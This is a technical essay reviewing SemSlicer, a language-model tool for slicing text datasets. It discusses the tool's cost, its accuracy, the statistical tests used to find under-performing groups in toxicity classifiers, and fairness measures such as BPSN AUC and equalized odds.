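The paper gives two times for slicing 6,000 comments with examples in the prompt. The first, 13.5 minutes, is based on SemSlicer's average speed of 7.40 texts per second across the four datasets. The second, 15.5 minutes, is based on its speed of 6.45 per second on CivilComments, which has longer texts. Without examples in the prompt, the average speed was 14.07 per second and the job took about seven minutes. All these figures are for a machine with two A6000 graphics cards. At the CivilComments speed, slicing a million comments would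 take 43 hours and cost about $280 for each criterion.

### Semantic filtering in 2026

Prices have fallen since. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists current prices for open models. With eight examples in the prompt, 6,000 comments come to roughly 3.8 million tokens. At those prices, that would cost about $1.10 on Qwen 3.6 27B, 38 cents on Gemma 4 12B and 8 cents on the smallest Gemma 4 model used in the paper.

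Database researchers study semantic filters, which do the same job as semantic slicing, but they usually judge them by a different standard. They ask a large model, the "oracle", about every row and measure how often a cheaper system gives the same answer. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) calls it standard convention to treat the oracle as the ground truth. Because the score measures only agreement with the oracle, it can't show whether the oracle was right.

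By that standard, the cheaper systems can be reliable. Hou and colleagues set a target of 95% agreement and ran each of three systems 100 times on each of ten queries. LOTUS, the best known of the three, met the target in 982 of 1,000 runs while skipping 83% of the calls to the large model. ScaleDoc, which trains a small network on embeddings, met it in 850. A fourth system, Task Cascade, cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as asking the large model about every row, because its planning was so expensive. In *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation*, Hou and colleagues had also found cases where the cheap model settled no rows, including a simple query about whether a film review was positive.

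A 95% target does little to guard against errors on small slices, because a system could meet it for "Muslim" by always answering "no". In the *Cascadeability* study, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points on two datasets when one record in ten matched the query, but by less than three when nine in ten did.

*SEMA* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports precision and recall, and its results show how misleading accuracy can be. On one query that combined several filters, LOTUS was 99.6% accurate but found only 11.5% of the matching rows. Across five such queries, LOTUS's F1 ranged from 19% to 77%. These queries are harder than applying a single criterion, and the model was the older Gemma 3 12B, so the figures don't measure how well a current model would do on SemSlicer's slices.

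Putting several rows into a single prompt can save time, but researchers have reported different effects on accuracy. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) cut waiting time by a factor of up to 14 with no meaningful loss of accuracy, using five models and five workloads. Qi and colleagues found that batches of 16 consistently lowered quality on the four queries they tested. The effect may depend on the model, so a developer should compare batched and single-row answers on a sample before relying on batches.

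Results can also change from one run to the next. According to Hou and colleagues, *Same Query, Different Answer* (Hassanzadeh and Subramanian, 2026) showed that outputs can vary enough to make benchmarks less reliable, even at a temperature of 0. Yang and colleagues chose that setting for the student.

### Learning a slice from labels

In a November 2025 study that doesn't cite SemSlicer, Zhang and colleagues found that a few hundred human labels were enough for their classifiers to identify identity slices such as "female" and "christian". Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree", were harder. The 250 labels behind their best result on "disagree" would cost $18 at the crowdworker rate in the SemSlicer study. Labelling the comments with the least certain classifications worked better than labelling comments at random.

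SemSlicer's best automatic version, by contrast, scored only 42.5% on "female" and 51.0% on "christian". This may be because labelled examples show which cases annotators counted, which a single word doesn't specify. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues report accuracy instead of F1.

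## Whether the slices reveal failing groups and unfairness

A developer can still use an imperfect slice to tell correctly whether the classifier does worse on these comments than on the rest. To find out how often this works, Yang and colleagues used one model for each of their four datasets and compared its task accuracy on each slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset. They did this once with the ground-truth slices and once with the slices from SemSlicer's best automatic version.

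They called a slice under-performing if its accuracy was lower and Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. The test compares the counts of right and wrong answers in two groups and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. For example, the published size and accuracy of the "homosexual" slice in CivilComments fit only one count, 24 right answers out of 29. The model was wrong on 6.5% of the whole dataset, so it would get about two of 29 random comments wrong. It would get five or more wrong, as it did in this slice, roughly 4% of the time, which is just under the 0.05 cutoff.

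Seven of the 26 ground-truth slices under-performed. SemSlicer's versions of those seven under-performed too, and so did its version of the "gay" slice in HateCheck, a false alarm. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Slice | Dataset | Slicing F1 | Accuracy on true slice | Accuracy on SemSlicer's slice | Accuracy on whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trans | HateCheck | 95.1 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
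| disabled | HateCheck | 67.4 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 69.4 |
| gay (false alarm) | HateCheck | 69.7 | 70.6 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| female | CivilComments | 42.5 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| homosexual | CivilComments | 40.9 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| muslim | CivilComments | 73.1 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| black | CivilComments | 69.1 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| white | CivilComments | 78.7 | 81.4 | 78.1 | 93.5 |

All seven weak slices concern groups of people. None of the 11 slices on hotel topics or product categories under-performed.

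### Why a rough slice can work

Suppose a share p of the comments in SemSlicer's slice really belong there, so that p is the slice's precision. If SemSlicer's mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = p × accuracy inside the true slice + (1 − p) × accuracy outside it.

The measured gap between the slice and the rest of the data is therefore the true gap multiplied by p. With a precision of 50%, a 10-point gap looks like a 5-point gap. Comments that SemSlicer misses at random do less harm, because they leave the measured accuracy the same on average and only make it noisier.

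Low precision also brings in extra comments, and a larger slice makes a small gap easier to detect. Under the same assumption, the statistical signal (the gap divided by its standard error) is multiplied by about √(precision × recall). This factor is never lower than F1, so a slice with an F1 of 70% keeps at least 70% of the signal. A moderately accurate slice can therefore be good enough to find a weak group, though not to measure how weak it is.

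The "homosexual" slice roughly follows this pattern. If SemSlicer found all 29 comments, its F1 of 40.9% implies a precision of 26%, and the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 90.7%. The actual figure was 87.8%, so the comments SemSlicer added were probably harder for the classifier than average. Yang and colleagues' check of 40 supposed mistakes suggests that some of these comments may really have been about homosexuality.

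### When the extra texts are the hard ones

The false alarm on "gay" shows what happens when the assumption fails. Yang and colleagues don't report which texts SemSlicer wrongly included, but their totals fit a simple explanation. Texts about gay people make up 14.8% of HateCheck, and the model was right on 70.6% of them. Texts about trans people make up 12.4%, and it was right on only 53.3%. If SemSlicer had put every text from both groups in its "gay" slice, then

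precision = 14.8 / (14.8 + 12.4) = 54%,

F1 = 2 × 0.54 × 1 / (0.54 + 1) = 70%,

measured accuracy = 0.54 × 70.6% + 0.46 × 53.3% = 63%.

The reported figures are 69.7% and 63.8%. This is a reconstruction, and other mixtures could give similar numbers, but a language model could plausibly answer "yes" when asked whether a text about trans people is "related to gay". A developer who trusted the result would have tried to fix the tested model's handling of gay people, when the problem was its handling of trans people.

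F1 does not predict this. The "disabled" slice had a slightly lower F1 than the "gay" slice, but its measured accuracy was within 1.4 points of its true accuracy.

Social scientists have had the same problem since they began using language models to label their data. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Eddie Yang and Dashun Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records and marks which ones mention a side effect. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on their scale. An annotator who made random mistakes on 15% of records produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time. One mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in patients who didn't, which gave 1.43. In slicing, the labels say who is in the group instead of what happened to them, but errors affect the results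 in the same way. Random errors shrink a difference, while systematic ones can hide or exaggerate it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this matters. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. The most capable models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. The most common error was missing a real effect. SemSlicer did far better, with one wrong verdict in 26, which may be partly because the gaps it tested were larger. The risk of a wrong conclusion in Baumann's study was highest, approaching 70%, where the true p-value was near 0.05. Most of the weak slices in the SemSlicer study were less borderline, with gaps of up to 22 points.

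Baumann and colleagues also showed that a researcher could deliberately produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, just by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt. A developer who keeps rewording the question in SemSlicer could do the same by accident, so it is safer to settle the wording before looking at the classifier's accuracy on the slice.

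Labelling some comments by hand also helps. The developer can read a random 100 comments from the slice, discard those that don't belong, and compute accuracy on the rest. This removes the effect of low precision, but not the effect of comments that SemSlicer missed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that uses a hand-labelled subset to correct statistics computed from a model's labels. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, such corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

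### How much seven out of seven proves

Seven slices are too few to estimate SemSlicer's detection rate precisely. If the true rate were only 59%, SemSlicer would still find all seven about one time in 40, so 59% is the bottom of the usual 95% interval. One false alarm out of 19 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 26%. Both intervals assume that the slices are independent, which they aren't. Five of the seven come from one dataset and one classifier, and, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) points out, a comment in CivilComments can belong to several groups at once.

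The seven may also include groups on which the classifier isn't actually weak. Yang and colleagues describe no correction for running 26 tests, and two of the seven barely met the threshold for under-performing. The figures for "muslim" are consistent with 62 correct answers out of 71. One more correct answer would have kept that slice from counting as under-performing, and the same is true of "homosexual".

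The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit when there are more tests. For the seventh smallest of 26 p-values, the limit is 0.05 × 7/26, or about 0.013. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives p-values of 0.04 to 0.05 for both "muslim" and "homosexual", so neither would pass, but the other five would.

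SemSlicer's agreement with the ground truth on those two slices is weak confirmation because both versions contain many of the same comments. If the classifier happened to make a few extra mistakes on the 71 comments about Muslims, it would appear to perform poorly on both versions of that slice. The developer needs new comments to rule out this possibility.

Results from Repantis and colleagues suggest that weak slices may not be separate faults. In one test, they made some questions harder by requiring more lookups, and five of the six patterns their procedure confirmed were versions of that difficulty. The "Black" and "white" slices may be a similar case. Many comments about race mention both groups, so a classifier that struggles with arguments about race would do badly on both slices.

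### Groups too small to judge

A model may do poorly on a slice even if Fisher's test doesn't count the slice as weak. The model got half of the 12 or so texts in AdaTest's "pool" slice wrong, compared with about a third of the whole dataset, but the difference was not significant. With so few texts, it would have had to get about eight of the 12 wrong for the test to count the slice as weak.

Real audits often have too few people in each group to reliably detect gaps in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for models that predict patients' health risks, simulates how often an audit would detect a gap of 0.05. With 500 patients per group, the audit would detect it 9% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 8,000 patients per group. The study's benchmark had 78 groups, with a median of 308 patients, and none came close to 8,000.

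*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows how to work out the limit in advance by calculating the smallest disparity that could reach significance in a group of a given size. A developer can do this for each slice to tell which results are meaningful. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group below the limit as unresolved and reporting its size, a confidence interval and the smallest effect the test could have found. If there is reason to suspect harm in such a group, it recommends looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

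One option for a toxicity classifier is to write test sentences from templates. Röttger and colleagues did this for HateCheck, which uses the same 421 sentences for each of seven groups, with only the group's name changed. One model they tested correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women and between 69% and 74% of those about each of the other six groups. Differences in topic or style can't explain that gap. These templates also supply about nine in ten of the texts in the "trans" and "disabled" slices, so the results for those two slices are better evidence that naming the group affects the model than anything in CivilComments.

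### Equal accuracy, unequal false alarms

The developer in the running example noticed that the classifier flagged harmless comments about Muslims. Accuracy measures that fault poorly because it counts a false alarm the same as a missed insult. Suppose the developer takes 100 comments about Muslims and 100 others, and 20 in each set are abusive.

| | Comments about Muslims | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
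| Abusive comments flagged | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Harmless comments left alone | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 12.5% | 0% |

The test Yang and colleagues used would not detect a problem here, even though people who write harmlessly about Muslims have one in eight of their comments removed and nobody else has any removed.

The opposite can happen too. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments in CivilComments are toxic, but 28.4% of those that mention homosexuality are. Imagine a classifier that is right on 98% of harmless comments and 42% of toxic ones, whatever group they mention. Its overall accuracy would be 93.5%, the same as the real classifier's. On comments about homosexuality it would be

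0.716 × 98% + 0.284 × 42% = 82.1%,

which is within a point of the 82.8% that Yang and colleagues measured. The real classifier's error rates may be quite different, but the whole gap could come from the mix of comments. The same calculation gives 90.3% for "female", where the measured figure was 87.3%, so it doesn't account for everything. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the general point that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually have different accuracy across groups, because the groups' data differ.

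Borkan and colleagues designed their measures to avoid this problem. A toxicity classifier usually gives each comment a score, and each measure is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of toxic comments in a group doesn't affect the result. The measures differ in where the two comments come from.

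| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC | the rest of the data | the group | false alarms on the group |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the rest of the data | missed abuse of the group |

They tried these on the first version of Perspective, Google's public toxicity classifier, using simple made-up sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, both close to perfect, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. The classifier could tell toxic sentences about homosexuality from harmless ones, but it tended to score the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences about other people. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version that Google trained to reduce this bias.

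A developer can compute all of these on a slice from SemSlicer if the comments have toxicity labels. Yang and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the model did poorly on the "muslim" slice because of false alarms.

### What the developer means by fair

In the chapter *Fairness* of his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), Kästner writes that no single definition of fairness is universally accepted and describes three common measures. Anti-classification requires that the model's answer not change when only a protected attribute (such as religion) does. Group fairness requires the model to give each group a positive outcome equally often. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to each be equal across groups.

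For toxic comments, equalized odds comes closest to the developer's complaint. Group fairness would require the classifier to flag comments about homosexuality no more often than others, even though a larger share of them are abusive. HateCheck's templates come close to testing anti-classification, and a single failure is enough to show that a model violates this criterion, as when changing "Christian" to "Muslim" changes its answer.

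Kästner regards the choice between such measures as a requirements question, on which the people affected may disagree. He also argues that almost all the hard problems of fairness concern the whole system. For example, a false alarm may delay a comment by an hour if a moderator reviews every flagged comment, but it silences the writer if the site deletes flagged comments automatically.

A classifier's errors on a slice may harm people outside the group the slice is named after. A slice of comments about Muslims contains comments by Muslims, their neighbours and people who hate them. Wrongly flagging one of these comments harms whoever wrote it, while missing an abusive one harms the Muslims who read it. To find out whether a site treats its Muslim users worse than others, a developer would need to know who wrote each comment, and slicing prompts can't provide that information.

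The "white" slice is a further reason not to treat a gap in accuracy as proof of discrimination. The classifier was less accurate on comments about white people (81.4%) than on comments about Muslims (87.3%). It might discriminate more against white people, or comments about race might be harder to judge.

Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, treat weak slices as starting points for an investigation. They also show that the choice of measure can change which group looks worse off. In their example of 16 invented loan applicants, the model is right about all seven women but only 67% of the nine men. However, the women it turned down would need to raise their incomes by 45.2 on average to get the loan, while the men it turned down would need to raise theirs by only 24.9.

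### A researcher who wanted a different slice

Yang and colleagues also tried SemSlicer with one outside user, a researcher they found through their contacts. The researcher was studying how closely language models' judgements of social situations match those of people from different backgrounds, and had found that the models agreed best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. It was still unclear whether this pattern varied with the text's topic. Yang and colleagues made six slices for the researcher, including "gender", "age" and "religion", and watched for an hour as the researcher looked through them and thought aloud.

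The "gender" slice contained many texts that only used words like "he" or "she". These matched the template's phrase "related to" but were no use to the researcher, who realised while reading them that the interesting texts were about imbalances of power. Yang and colleagues then made three new slices in seven minutes, one for power imbalance in general, one for imbalances linked to gender and one for those linked to age. This time the researcher agreed with most of the selections. Some were instructive, such as one involving a mother-in-law.

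An F1 score would not have revealed this problem, because a slice can match the wrong criterion perfectly. The developer of the toxicity classifier may also have to read some results before knowing which comments about Muslims matter.

In the new slices, the researcher also found a pattern they had not seen in the full dataset. On texts about age-related power imbalance, the model agreed most with millennials, and agreement dropped sharply for people over 40. The researcher found this while comparing several slices and age groups, and Yang and colleagues report no significance test for it, so it is a hypothesis to check on new data.
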